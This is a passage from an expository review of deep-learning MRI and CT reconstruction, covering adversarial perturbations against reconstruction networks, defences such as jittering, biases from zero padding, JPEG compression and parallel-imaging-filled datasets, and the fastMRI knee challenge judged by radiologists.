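Darestani and colleagues later ran a more systematic version of the symbol test at R = 4. They placed a bright 3 × 3-pixel square at every possible position in an image, reconstructed each version, and mapped the error inside the square. Compressed sensing and VarNet both did worse where the surrounding image was dark. Since compressed sensing involves no training, the researchers concluded that learning did not cause this dependence on position. Inserting a symbol at only one place may therefore give a result that does not hold elsewhere in the image.

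### Why more measurements can make an image worse

Extra measurements reduced the quality of the images that Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN produced, although they normally improve the image with a classical method. The immediate cause is that researchers train such a network for one sampling pattern, which doesn't ensure that it works well with another.

The networks' designs suggest an explanation, which Antun and colleagues did not test. Ell 50 and Med 50 start from a standard CT reconstruction called filtered back-projection. With only 50 angles, this image contains strong streaks, and the network learns to calculate a correction that removes them. If the scanner measures 200 angles, the streaks are fainter and lie elsewhere, but the network still applies corrections it learned from 50-angle images, so it can damage a better starting image by removing errors that are no longer there.

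Deep MRI, the only network that improved with more samples, differs from the others in two ways. After each of its five stages, it replaces the calculated k-space values with the real measurements wherever the scanner took a sample, so every additional sample goes straight into the final image. Its developers also varied the sampling pattern during training while keeping the total at 33 per cent. MRI-VN has a weaker form of data consistency, which pulls the image towards the measurements without replacing values, and its image quality levelled off. DAGAN has no such step when it reconstructs a scan. These results fit the explanation that stronger data consistency helps a network use extra samples, but comparing five networks with many other differences cannot confirm it.

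Changing the sampling can cause this failure without any unusual noise. Antun and colleagues point out that Philips scanners with compressed sensing let the operator change the amount of undersampling for every scan. A hospital using networks like these might need a separate one for each setting, possibly hundreds. This failure also has a more obvious remedy than the others, since a manufacturer can restrict each network to the settings it was trained on.

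### Whether classical methods are any more stable

The compressed-sensing control tested whether the perturbed measurements still contained enough information for a good image. The main version combined total variation with shearlets, which resemble wavelets but can also follow edges in different directions. It reconstructed the perturbed Deep MRI data without visible harm, and a wavelet version did the same for MRI-VN. A better image than the networks produced was therefore possible from the same data.

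The control cannot show that only neural networks have these instabilities, although Antun and colleagues also wanted to use it for that. The search had tailored every perturbation to a network, and nobody had searched for one that would harm compressed sensing.

Darestani and colleagues carried out the missing search for perturbations that harm compressed sensing. The search is harder for compressed sensing than for a network because compressed sensing reconstructs the image through a long optimisation, which makes the effect of a small input change difficult to calculate. They adjusted the image and the perturbation together, favouring images that were sparse, fitted the perturbed measurements and were far from the true image. They then kept the perturbation, discarded the image, and ran ordinary compressed sensing on the perturbed data.

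The test used ten fastMRI knee images and perturbations of up to 8 per cent of the size of the k-space data. It compared compressed sensing, a U-Net, VarNet and ConvDecoder, which reconstructs each scan without any training examples. Each method was vulnerable to perturbations made for it. Perturbations made for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on compressed sensing, as in the earlier study. Those made for compressed sensing significantly damaged its own reconstructions but had only a mild effect on the U-Net's. The result was similar when compressed sensing used other common sparse representations of an image instead of wavelets.

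The experiment does not show which method is the most stable, because a search may stop at a perturbation that is harmful but not the worst, and it may come closer to the worst for one method than for another. Darestani and colleagues make this point and decline to rank the four methods.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about networks. They trained more than 25 networks for several tasks, from recovering simple one-dimensional signals to reconstructing simulated ellipses and fastMRI knees. For each task they also attacked total variation, by treating the steps of its algorithm as layers of a network. They limited the perturbation to a fixed size, started the search from several random points and kept the worst result.

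The knee experiment used about 17,000 training images and simulated a scan along 50 radial lines, which covered 17 per cent of k-space. The table gives the average NRMSE, in per cent, for 30 test images when the added noise was 2.5 per cent of the size of the measurements.

| Method | No added noise | Random noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
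| Fully learned network, related to AUTOMAP | 7.98 | 8.08 | 10.19 |
| Unrolled network | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

Without added noise, all three networks were more accurate than total variation, and the gap grew under adversarial attack. Total variation is very well suited to the simulated ellipses and was the most accurate method on them without added noise, but the networks were about as robust.

Genzel and colleagues also ran total-variation reconstruction on measurements they had perturbed to harm the unrolled network. The same false ellipses appeared in both reconstructions. The perturbation had put evidence of the ellipses into the data, so a method that fits its data would show them. In the earlier Deep MRI images, by contrast, compressed sensing was unaffected.

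The robustness depended partly on the sampling pattern. When the researchers switched from radial lines to the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge at R = 4, both total variation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scan now covered 23 per cent of k-space. Parallel lines leave whole strips of k-space empty, so some vertical features of the image lie close to the null space. The favourable numbers in the table come from the easier radial pattern and a simulated single-coil scan.

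Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed the dispute and found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical methods. Two of the reviewers also wrote the compressed sensing study with Darestani, so the review is not fully independent, but the experiments do support its conclusion. Antun and colleagues showed by example that good networks can fail badly, but did not test whether classical methods fail under the same tests.

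### Worst-case noise and scanner noise

An adversarial search needs someone who knows the network's weights and can alter the data. Darestani and colleagues note that an MRI scanner is a closed system with no such adversary. Genzel and colleagues likewise regard random noise as the more realistic threat. In their knee experiment, the worst perturbation raised the error at least 15 times as much as random noise of the same size, both for the networks and for total-variation reconstruction.

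The gap is large because a harmful perturbation has to change tens of thousands of numbers in particular directions at once. Deep MRI works with images of 256 × 256 pixels and a third of the k-space samples, or about 21,600. Each sample has a real and an imaginary part, which makes roughly 43,000 numbers. Random noise spreads evenly over all of them. If the noise has the same total size as a harmful perturbation, the part of it in the harmful direction is typically only 1/√43,000 of the total, or about half a per cent. This explains why a network can pass every test with random noise and still fail under a deliberate search. It doesn't estimate how often the network fails, because there may be many harmful directions.

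Antun and colleagues tested whether the failure depends on one exact perturbation. They took the weakest perturbation for Deep MRI, added random noise a quarter of its size, and reconstructed the image again. The same artefact appeared, so a whole region of similar perturbations causes the failure. From this they argued that harmful perturbations have a probability above zero and are "not necessarily rare events".

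The test supports only a narrower conclusion, that random noise did not cancel a harmful perturbation still present at full strength. Adding random noise alone many times and counting the artefacts would have been more informative. Elsewhere in the paper, Antun and colleagues concede that large statistical tests might show that such artefacts are rare, and that instability should not rule out the use of deep learning.

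They also explain that the frequency is hard to estimate because the disturbance in a real scan combines generic noise with the effects of movement, unusual anatomy and faulty equipment, which are far from random. Darestani and colleagues give similar examples, including a failed receiver coil and drift in the scanner's magnetic field. Tests with random noise do not cover these disturbances. Adversarial tests may include similar disturbances but do not show how likely they are.

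### Perturbations aimed at a ligament

Average errors also don't show where in an image the errors are. In the knee experiment by Genzel and colleagues, the worst perturbation raised the unrolled network's NRMSE from 7.08 to 9.20 per cent. If the new error was unrelated to the old one, it was √(9.20² − 7.08²), or about 5.9 per cent of the image. Erasing the 5 × 5 pixel lesion in the earlier worked example gave an error of only about 0.8 per cent, so in squared terms the perturbation added as much error as erasing about 50 such lesions. But in the published example, most of the added error was tiny vessel-like structures in the fat near the edge of the image, and the centre of the knee, which matters most medically, was largely unaffected.

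In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) searched for noise that did the most damage inside the boxes that mark injuries in the fastMRI+ annotations, whereas the earlier search had counted damage anywhere in the image. They attacked a U-Net and a VarNet at R = 4 and R = 8, adding noise of up to 2.5 per cent of each receiver coil's signal to that coil's data. The noise they measured in the background of the original scans was of a similar scale.

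A senior radiologist helped the researchers interpret the results. In one knee, the complete scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. At R = 8 with 2 per cent adversarial noise, the ligament looked thicker in the U-Net's image, which could suggest an acute injury. The VarNet's image could have led to a false diagnosis of an old tear. In another knee, the ligament had ruptured, but the attack made it look more uniform and better defined, and a radiologist might miss the rupture. When the researchers aimed the attack at the whole image instead, this ligament's appearance changed much less. The difference in target accounts for at least part of the disagreement with Genzel and colleagues.

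The noise in these attacks is realistic in amount but not in pattern. The second attack is closer to something that could happen to a patient, such as lying at a slightly different angle. Morshuis and colleagues rotated the image by up to 5 degrees, calculated new measurements, reconstructed an image from them and rotated it back. They tried angles in steps of 0.1 degrees and kept the one that gave the worst reconstruction. For one knee, a rotation of 4.9 degrees blurred the ligament in the U-Net's reconstruction enough that a mild sprain might be mistaken for a tear. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the image from the complete scan.

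Rotation did less damage than adversarial noise because the search could adjust only the angle. But a patient could easily lie at the angles it found, and neighbouring angles also lowered the similarity score. Those angles were still the worst cases, and the published examples do not show how many knees would be misdiagnosed at a typical angle. Morshuis and colleagues also had to shrink both networks to fit their computers, halving the number of channels and cutting the VarNet from 12 rounds to 8. They expected the full-sized versions to behave similarly but did not test them.

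In the more recent *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck tried to make full-sized, pretrained versions of the same two designs add a specific false detail to fastMRI knee and brain images. They first reconstructed a scan normally with the network and drew a short white line in the centre of the result. Over 150 steps, they then optimised a change to the k-space data so that the network's output would include the line. The objective rewarded a match with the line and penalised changes elsewhere in the image.

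The changes were almost undetectable in the input. When the researchers converted the original and altered data into images without a network, the two versions differed by an average NRMSE of at most 0.02. The networks' reconstructions differed much more. The U-Net's two reconstructions differed by an average of 0.23 on multi-coil knee scans and 0.76 on brain scans, and the VarNet's by 0.42 and 0.10. Neither network was more robust on both kinds of scan.

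An NRMSE of 0.76 is too large to come from a short line alone. In many cases, the attack distorted the image far beyond the target, for example by changing the shape of the knee joint or adding what looked like extra folds in the brain. Buğday and colleagues judged such distortions biologically plausible and likely to mislead an expert, but they don't report having radiologists read the images.

They then looked for a way to detect the attack without a reference image. For each scan, they compared the network's reconstruction with one made by total variation, expecting the two to differ more when the data had been altered. With each metric (PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM), the scores for clean and altered scans overlapped almost completely. One likely reason is that the two methods already produce rather different images from clean data. The approach also assumes that total variation is reliable, but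 the experiments with perturbations tailored to classical methods cast doubt on that.

The experiments by Buğday and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise in practice purely from noise. The perturbations look like random noise, but a program optimised each one, and the study includes no comparison with random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues' results with random noise suggest the opposite, although they came from different networks and used a different measure of failure.

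### Defences

The simplest defence is to add noise to the measurements during training, which is called jittering. Genzel and colleagues added new noise of varying strength each time they used a training example, so the network trained on nearly clean data as well as noisy data. The noise raises the training error if the network amplifies components that the scanner barely registers, so training discourages that amplification.

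To test the effect of jittering, researchers trained pairs of networks with and without it. One pair, of unrolled networks, reconstructed handwritten digits from incomplete data. Without jittering, the error rose sharply once the adversarial noise reached about 15 per cent of the measurements. The other pair, of U-Nets, reconstructed simulated CT scans of ellipses from 60 angles. With only 1 per cent adversarial noise, the U-Net trained without jittering amplified almost invisible distortions in its starting image, while the one trained with it gave a clearly better result.

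There is still reason to use jittering with real patient scans, even though they always contain noise. In retrospective subsampling, the network's input and the reference image share the same noise, so the network trains as if its measurements were perfect. Genzel and colleagues therefore recommend adding more noise. They used jittering for their fastMRI networks, but both comparisons with and without it used simulated measurements.

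The three networks that Gottschling and colleagues trained with different amounts of noise showed the same gain in stability but were less accurate. Training with noise does not always make a network stable. AUTOMAP's training data already included noisy measurements, yet it was highly unstable in the test by Antun and colleagues. The amount and type of noise may explain this, as may the network's design, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

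Evidence is mixed on whether data consistency helps against adversarial attacks. In the experiments by Genzel and colleagues, unrolled networks that repeatedly compared their image with the measurements were usually the most accurate under attack. Morshuis and colleagues expected a similar advantage for the VarNet. It started with a higher score than the U-Net, but as the attack grew stronger, both scores fell at about the same rate. A data-consistency step also cannot detect an adversarial perturbation, because it treats the altered measurements as correct.

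Heckel and colleagues describe other defences that make an unrolled method more robust by restricting its network to functions with properties known as convexity and monotonicity. Roughly, these properties prevent the repeated steps from amplifying a small difference without limit. A strict version of the restriction can reduce image quality, but they also cite a newer version that applies only near realistic images and improved robustness without that loss.

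A developer can also train a network on adversarial perturbations, generating new ones as the network improves. Genzel and colleagues cite a more elaborate defence by Raj, Bresler and Li that produced robust networks, but found that ordinary random noise was enough for their own. Buğday and colleagues propose using their attack in this way to reduce hallucinations, but have not yet tried it. They are more doubtful about training a second network to detect altered scans, because attackers have repeatedly defeated such detectors in image classification by adapting to them. That objection is weaker in a hospital, where disturbances come from patients and equipment and do not adapt to the detector.

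Stable reconstruction does not protect software that later reads the image from the effects of small perturbations. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed images of handwritten digits from incomplete measurements, then passed them to a network that identified the digit. Small perturbations of the measurements made this network misidentify digits that a person could still easily recognise. This happened with both total variation and learned reconstruction. A hospital that uses automatic diagnosis would have to test the whole chain, from the measurements to the final label.

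## How hidden processing of public data inflated reported accuracy

Most public MRI images have been processed in ways their users cannot see. Scanner software enlarges the images, and databases sometimes compress them. Testing a reconstruction method on these images may be easier than it appears and give the method too high a score. This can happen whether or not the method uses a neural network, and without any adversarial perturbation.

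Shimron, Tamir and colleagues found the problem when they failed to replicate the promising results of a medical imaging study. They realised only after several months that the study had used preprocessed images, according to the Cockrell School of Engineering's *'Off Label' Use of Imaging Databases Could Lead to Bias* (2022). To measure the effect, they took raw fastMRI data, processed copies of it in controlled steps, and tuned, trained and tested three reconstruction methods on each version. The underlying scans were the same every time, so the differences in score came from the processing. They call publishing results biased in this way an implicit data crime, "implicit" because the researchers usually don't know about the processing.

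### Turning finished images back into k-space

Researchers who use synthetic k-space in place of raw data usually compute it from public collections of finished MRI images. Curators intended these collections for other tasks, such as outlining organs or finding markers of disease, but a Fourier transform turns any of the images into an array that looks like a complete scan.

An older mistake of this kind is the inverse crime, in which a tester simulates the measurements with the same simplified model that the method later uses to reconstruct the image, so errors in the model cancel out. For example, if both steps treat the patient as a grid of 128 × 128 uniform squares, the test ignores how real anatomy varies within each square. *Development of a Solvability Map*, a tomography paper, avoids this by simulating the measurements from phantoms of 384 × 384 pixels, merging the detector readings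 in threes, adding noise and reconstructing on a 128 × 128 grid. An inverse crime can also be useful for checking a program. *A Simple but Universal Fully Linearized ADMM Algorithm* includes a deliberate one for CT, because a correct program should recover the phantom almost perfectly from complete and exact data. This test doesn't measure how well the program would work on patients.

Missing phase also makes a test easier. Each pixel of a raw MRI image is a complex number, with a magnitude and a phase, but scanners usually export only the magnitude. Nearly all clinical sites discard the raw k-space and keep magnitude images for most types of scan, according to *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* (2026). Without phase, k-space is symmetric, so the value at each position determines the value at the opposite position. If a random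 mask keeps a quarter of the positions, the chance that it keeps a given position or its opposite is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent. A method that can use the symmetry is therefore tested at an acceleration closer to R = 2.3 than to R = 4.

Shimron and colleagues considered this advantage obvious and concentrated on two steps that researchers more easily overlook, zero padding and JPEG compression.

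### Zero padding step by step

Suppose a scanner records 320 × 320 k-space values with each receiver coil. The software often surrounds these values with zeros to fill a 640 × 640 grid before applying the inverse Fourier transform. The resulting image has four times as many pixels and looks smoother, but it contains no more detail because the added values are all zeros. The software then combines the coil images by squaring their magnitudes at each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root, and a database stores the result.

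Later, a researcher downloads the image and transforms it back into a 640 × 640 k-space. The true data lie in the central 320 × 320 region. The outer region, originally all zeros, now contains small artificial values produced by squaring and taking roots. The array looks like a complete high-resolution scan, so the researcher applies a sampling mask to all of it.

Most masks for compressed sensing keep more samples near the centre of k-space than near the edge. Padding leaves all the true data nearer the centre, so the mask keeps a larger share of them than of the whole grid. Shimron and colleagues tested masks that kept 17 per cent of the whole grid, a nominal acceleration of R = 6. At 2× padding, which many commercial scanners apply by default, a strongly centre-weighted mask kept 38 per cent of the true data, so the real acceleration was R = 2.6. A weakly centre-weighted mask kept 24 per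 cent, or R = 4.1.

In the 640 × 640 example, the grid has 409,600 positions, of which 102,400 contain real measurements and 307,200 are padding. The mask keeps 38 per cent of the real measurements, about 38,900, and 10 per cent of the padding, about 30,700. More than half of the roughly 69,600 samples therefore fall on the quarter of the grid that contains real measurements.

The 2× padding must double each axis, as in this example. If it doubled only the total area, the true data would fill half the grid. Keeping 38 per cent of that data would then take up 19 per cent of the grid, which is more than the whole mask covers.

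Padding does not change the effective rate if the mask is uniform, because the mask then keeps 17 per cent of both the centre and the edge. But even mild centre-weighting changes it somewhat. The fastMRI rule for knees at R = 4 would keep 160 of 640 padded lines, the central 51 and 109 others chosen at random. About 101 of the 160 would fall among the 320 true lines, so the real R would be about 3.2.

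### How much padding improved the scores

For the main experiment, Shimron and colleagues used 1,427 knee slices from 80 people for training and 122 slices from seven other people for testing. They made five versions of the data, each with a different amount of padding, and simulated scans at a nominal R of 4.

The researchers tested compressed sensing with wavelets, dictionary learning and the network MoDL. Dictionary learning builds a collection of small image patches from the incomplete scan itself and describes the image as a combination of a few of them. MoDL is an unrolled network, which here alternated between a U-Net and a data-consistency step for six rounds. They tuned every method separately for each version of the data, as someone who had downloaded that version would do. Tuning dictionary learning alone took 77,686 trial runs and more than four weeks on 200 processors.

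The table gives the average NRMSE on the test slices.

| Method | Centre-weighting of the mask | No padding | 2× padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Compressed sensing | Strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning | Weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Dictionary learning | Strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| MoDL | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
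| MoDL | Strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

Padding lowered the error of every method by 26 to 42 per cent and raised SSIM by 0.02 to 0.06. The absolute errors are far below the fastMRI baseline's 0.14, probably because the normalisation differs, so the relative changes are more informative.

The reconstructions from padded data also looked sharper, and in one knee image an abnormality was easier to see with all three methods. The improvement is real, since the methods had more true measurements to work with. But reporting it as a result for R = 4 is a mistake, because a scanner that took only a quarter of the measurements would not produce such a good image.

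Because memory was limited, the researchers trained MoDL on patches a quarter of the image's width and height, but they tested it on whole images. More importantly, every version of the data, including the one without padding, consisted of single-coil magnitude images, so even the baseline benefited from the missing phase. The table shows only the effect of padding, and the total gap between a score on public images and performance on a scanner's raw output could be larger.

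### JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Faint patterns, which mostly carry fine detail, often round to zero. A quality factor controls how coarse the rounding is, and lower numbers mean heavier compression. The default in the software that Shimron and colleagues used is 75.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 12 and 9, so their sum is 21 and their difference is 3. Heavy compression might round the difference to zero and store both pixels as 10.5. A researcher then simulates a scan at R = 2 that measures only the sum, and reconstructs the image with a penalty on differences between neighbours. The method returns 10.5 for both pixels, which matches the stored image exactly but is wrong by 1.5 at each pixel compared with the original. Comparing the result with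 the stored image hides this error because compression had already removed the detail that the method could not recover.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with wavelets and patches. A compressed image can be described with fewer of them than the original, so it fits the sparsity assumption better. A network trained on compressed images can learn a similarly simple description.

Shimron and colleagues compared uncompressed data with three levels of compression. The table gives the average NRMSE for the heaviest compression, a quality factor of 20.

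| Method | R | No compression | Quality factor 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 2 | 0.0091 | 0.0030 | −67% |
| Compressed sensing | 3 | 0.0127 | 0.0065 | −48% |
| Compressed sensing | 4 | 0.0149 | 0.0091 | −39% |
| Dictionary learning | 2 | 0.0114 | 0.0073 | −36% |
| Dictionary learning | 3 | 0.0155 | 0.0117 | −25% |
| Dictionary learning | 4 | 0.0195 | 0.0166 | −15% |
| MoDL | 2 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | −44% |
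| MoDL | 3 | 0.0095 | 0.0058 | −39% |
| MoDL | 4 | 0.0111 | 0.0071 | −36% |

Heavier compression lowered the errors even though it made the images look worse. The relative gain was smaller at higher R for all three methods, possibly because with fewer measurements, more of the error comes from larger structures, which compression preserves.

The study's abstract gives the maximum improvement as 48 per cent, but its table includes a larger one of 67 per cent. The preprint, *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021), has the same table, and its abstract describes an improvement of 25 to 48 per cent "in some cases". Those are the lowest and highest figures for R = 3, so the 48 per cent maximum may come from that setting.

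The 48 per cent improvement came from heavily compressed data, which made the images look worse. The Cockrell School's account, however, describes processed data as giving images that were up to 48 per cent better and visibly clearer and sharper. Padding did make the images sharper, but the largest gain from 2× padding was 42 per cent.

Default compression has a smaller effect. In one example with MoDL at R = 4, it lowered the NRMSE by 30 per cent, although the reconstructions looked much the same. In an earlier conference report on the project, Shimron and colleagues reported an effect of about 10 per cent for compressed sensing and dictionary learning. The two figures come from different experiments, and the size of the bias depends on the data and method as well as the compression.

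### Why the scores do not reveal the processing

Let x be the original image, x′ the processed copy in the database and x̂ the reconstruction. In a retrospective test, the researcher calculates the error from ‖x̂ − x′‖, because the database contains only x′. A doctor would care about ‖x̂ − x‖. By the triangle inequality,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

The last term is the damage from processing, which the score does not include. In the two-pixel JPEG example, the score is zero and that term accounts for the whole error.

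Shimron and colleagues report that the scores detect neither padding nor compression, but the two cases need different corrections. Compression removes detail from the reference image, so a comparison with the original would reveal the loss. Padding preserves nearly all the detail, so the reconstruction may be close to the original, but the stated acceleration factor needs correcting.

### Networks that move from padded to unpadded data

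A network developed on processed images would eventually have to work with raw scanner measurements. To simulate this, Shimron and colleagues tested networks trained on processed data with both processed and unprocessed versions of the same images. The networks trained with 2× padding performed up to 47 per cent worse on unpadded data. Close-ups of the meniscus were blurrier, and some fine details were barely visible. Networks trained on JPEG images also did worse on uncompressed ones, and the drop grew with the amount of processing.

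Much of the 47 per cent drop in the transfer test probably occurred because the unpadded test is harder, rather than because the network was trained on the wrong data. An unpadded test supplies fewer true measurements, which makes it harder for any network. With strong centre-weighting, MoDL's error was about two-thirds higher on unpadded data (0.0114) than on padded data (0.0068), even though the researchers had retrained it for each.

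In either case, a hospital would get worse images than the published score implied. But if the harder task causes most of the drop in accuracy, retraining the network on raw data would reverse only part of that drop.

### Datasets completed by parallel imaging

Some datasets with complete k-space contain calculated values as well as measured ones. Hospital scanners often skip samples and use parallel imaging to fill them in, and a curator may then release the completed k-space as a full scan. In *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis* (2024), Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir describe this as a further data crime. One of their examples is SKM-TEA, whose creators disclosed that they had filled in the data from scans at R = 2.

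Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. If the patient's true image is (15, 5), the reading is 20. The software fills in a difference of zero and stores (10, 10). A researcher later discards the difference from the stored image and reconstructs it with the same software, which again returns (10, 10). The error measured against the stored image is zero, although the reconstruction has missed the edge between the two pixels.

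Frenklak and colleagues tested this on a simulated phantom, a brain scan recorded with 32 coils, and brain slices from 300 people in fastMRI. They discarded some of the samples, filled the gaps by parallel imaging, then discarded samples from the completed data and reconstructed the images again. The measured errors were lower than when they started with fully sampled data. In the phantom test, the errors fell to zero when the researchers kept the same samples both times.

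The same three researchers explained the result mathematically in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (2025). Let y be the samples the scanner took, F the calculation that fills the whole grid from them, T the calculation that estimates the samples the researcher's mask keeps, and G the one that fills the grid from those. If all three are linear, the error the researcher measures is

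GTy − Fy

When the mask keeps exactly the scanner's samples, T changes nothing and G is the same calculation as F, so the two terms cancel for every patient, however inaccurate F is. If the scanner measured the whole grid, F has no effect and the error is genuine. Most real cases fall between these two extremes. In a simulated phantom of 32 × 32 pixels, filling in a scan at R = 2 before testing at R = 3 lowered the bound on the error slightly but noticeably.

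Both studies use linear parallel imaging instead of neural networks. A network would be unlikely to reproduce the filled-in values exactly, so its error would probably not fall to zero. But a network trained on such data would learn to imitate the output of parallel imaging, including its mistakes.

### Differences that remain with raw data

Using raw data avoids these biases, but discarding samples after a full scan (retrospective subsampling) still differs from never taking them. In many types of MRI scan, the tissue's signal changes during recording. Skipping samples shortens the recording and alters the signal in the samples that remain, while retrospective subsampling keeps the signal from the slower full scan.

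Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues, in *Death by Retrospective Undersampling* (2024), simulated this effect for a scan type in which the signal changes strongly. They made training data at R = 5 by discarding samples from complete scans of 15 synthetic brains, then trained an unrolled network on it. The root-mean-square error was 0.0035 on two other brains prepared in the same way. It rose to 0.0144, about four times as much, when they simulated a scanner that actually skipped the samples. Training on correctly simulated fast scans solved the problem.

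All of those scans were synthetic, and the effect is small or absent in scan types where the signal has settled into a steady state. But *Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) also found a difference on real scanners. Reconstructions of real fast scans had distorted shapes and local changes in contrast, while those from retrospective subsampling were closer to the complete scan. The review *Physics-Driven Deep Learning for Computational Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) calls retrospective subsampling of true raw data acceptable but warns that it misses some effects of the acquisition.

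### Whether rankings survive the bias

Researchers sometimes defend using processed data by arguing that they only want to know which method is better, and that processing should have little effect on the ranking if it helps every method. The study of real fast scans partly supports a similar argument, because its methods ranked in the same order on real and retrospective data. However, that comparison was about how samples were skipped and did not involve padding or compression.

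The results of Shimron and colleagues give the defence only partial support. Dictionary learning had the highest NRMSE in every row of both tables, with or without processing. But the order of the other two methods sometimes changed:

- At R = 2 without compression, MoDL had a much lower error than compressed sensing, 0.0064 against 0.0091. With heavy JPEG compression, compressed sensing came out ahead, 0.0030 against 0.0036.
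- With a weakly centre-weighted mask and no padding, the two methods tied on NRMSE, and compressed sensing had the higher SSIM, 0.91 against 0.89. With 2× padding, MoDL led on both scores, and its SSIM was 0.95 against 0.93.

Some of these differences are small, and the test slices came from only seven people. Still, the second reversal occurred with an amount of padding that scanners often apply by default. A ranking on processed data can therefore favour the method that benefits most from the processing.

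Shimron and colleagues accept that relative comparisons are sometimes useful, but they object mainly that readers also compare acceleration factors across papers. A team could claim good images at R = 10 when the effective acceleration was only 2. Researchers who used raw data could not match that claim and would find it harder to publish their more realistic results. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* similarly says that papers are very hard to compare when some use raw data and others use processed data, which tend to give better scores.

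### How common the practice is

No one in this literature has counted the papers affected. Shimron and colleagues noticed the practice more and more often while reviewing other researchers' work. They also calculated k-space from images in two public brain collections, IXI and the Human Connectome Project, and found signs of zero padding. They suggest that JPEG compression may be common because 73.3 per cent of websites use it, but that figure is weak evidence about medical databases.

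Other estimates are just as imprecise. In *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, Noordman, Yakar and colleagues (2023) write that researchers "often" synthesise k-space from images. Block's 2022 commentary on the study, *Subtle pitfalls in the search for faster medical imaging*, describes a growing number of impressive results that do not hold up in real use. It adds that earlier discussions of the inverse crime had usually been qualitative or anecdotal. An accurate count would be difficult because many papers do not report how their images were processed.

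Block lists several processing steps other than padding and compression that scanners apply before exporting an image, including distortion correction, intensity normalisation and noise reduction. Noise reduction might act much like JPEG compression, since it also removes faint detail from the reference, but Shimron and colleagues did not test it.

The original experiments did not include diffusion models, which researchers often train on processed images because these are plentiful. *Joint Non-Linear MRI Inversion with Diffusion Priors* (2023), for example, describes a model trained on images in DICOM, the standard hospital format. Training on processed images does not by itself inflate the score if the test uses raw data, but the model may learn the wrong features. *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* proposes a partial remedy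 in which a diffusion model adds realistic phase to magnitude images before another network trains on them.

*Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test by comparing diffusion models trained directly on incomplete MRI data with models trained on compressed-sensing reconstructions of such data. At the higher acceleration factors, the models trained on incomplete data generated images statistically closer to real ones, which shows that earlier processing can affect what a diffusion model learns. But the study evaluated newly generated images in this comparison, so the results do not measure how much padding or compression would inflate a reconstruction score.

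There is even less evidence for CT. Shimron and colleagues list CT among the fields where simulated or processed data could cause a similar bias, but leave the question to further research. Their percentages do not apply directly to CT, because zero padding of k-space is specific to MRI and CT sampling has no equivalent of a dense centre that a mask can favour.

### Guidelines for processed data

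Shimron and colleagues ask curators to describe every processing step in one place. For example, *Diff5T* (2024), a dataset of brain scans, provides the raw k-space separately from a version with artefacts corrected and missing samples filled in, and makes the processing scripts available. A user who tested a method on the filled-in version could still get a biased score, but would have the information needed to avoid it.

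For researchers who have no raw data, the guidelines recommend looking for padding in k-space, cropping it away and reporting all known processing. Padding often appears as a faint border around a brighter centre. Cropping works well if zero-padding is the only processing applied to the k-space. If the scanner has already combined the coils and discarded the phase, cropping restores the original grid size but not the lost information.

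The guidelines also recommend estimating the remaining bias by simulation. A researcher can apply the suspected processing to a smaller set of raw scans and compare the scores before and after. The code and trained networks from the original experiments are public in mikgroup's *data_crimes* repository, so other teams can adapt the procedure to a new method.

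## Benchmark challenges on unfamiliar scanners, judged by radiologists

A competition can avoid much of the bias that comes from processed images. The organisers supply raw k-space and score every team on the same scans. Two competitions based on fastMRI also had radiologists rank the best entries. The second included scans from manufacturers missing from the training data.

### The 2019 knee challenge

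*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the first challenge, which used the 1,594 fastMRI knee scans. Teams could enter three tracks. Two provided data from all 15 receiver coils, one at R = 4 and the other at R = 8. The third, at R = 4, combined the coils into a single signal to make it easier for newcomers to take part. The organisers hoped for clinically acceptable images at R = 4 and included R = 8 to see how the methods would fail. All 33 entries were neural networks.

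The organisers picked the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track. They sent seven radiologists five randomly chosen cases from each finalist, along with the images from the complete scans. The radiologists ranked the finalists by overall image quality.

With all coils at R = 8, five of the seven radiologists ranked the entry with the highest SSIM first, and the other two ranked it second. At R = 4, the four finalists all had SSIM scores between 0.927 and 0.928, and the radiologists disagreed. The entry with the highest SSIM tied for last place. Three radiologists ranked one of the two tied entries first, and the other four ranked it last.

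In the single-coil track, the radiologists' favourite again had the highest SSIM, but they ranked the entry with the lowest root-mean-square error last. Knoll and colleagues conclude that SSIM was consistent with the radiologists' preferences, including at R = 4, where neither separated the finalists clearly. However, SSIM had already determined which entries the radiologists saw, so this design could not show whether they would have preferred an excluded entry with a lower score.

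### The 2020 brain challenge

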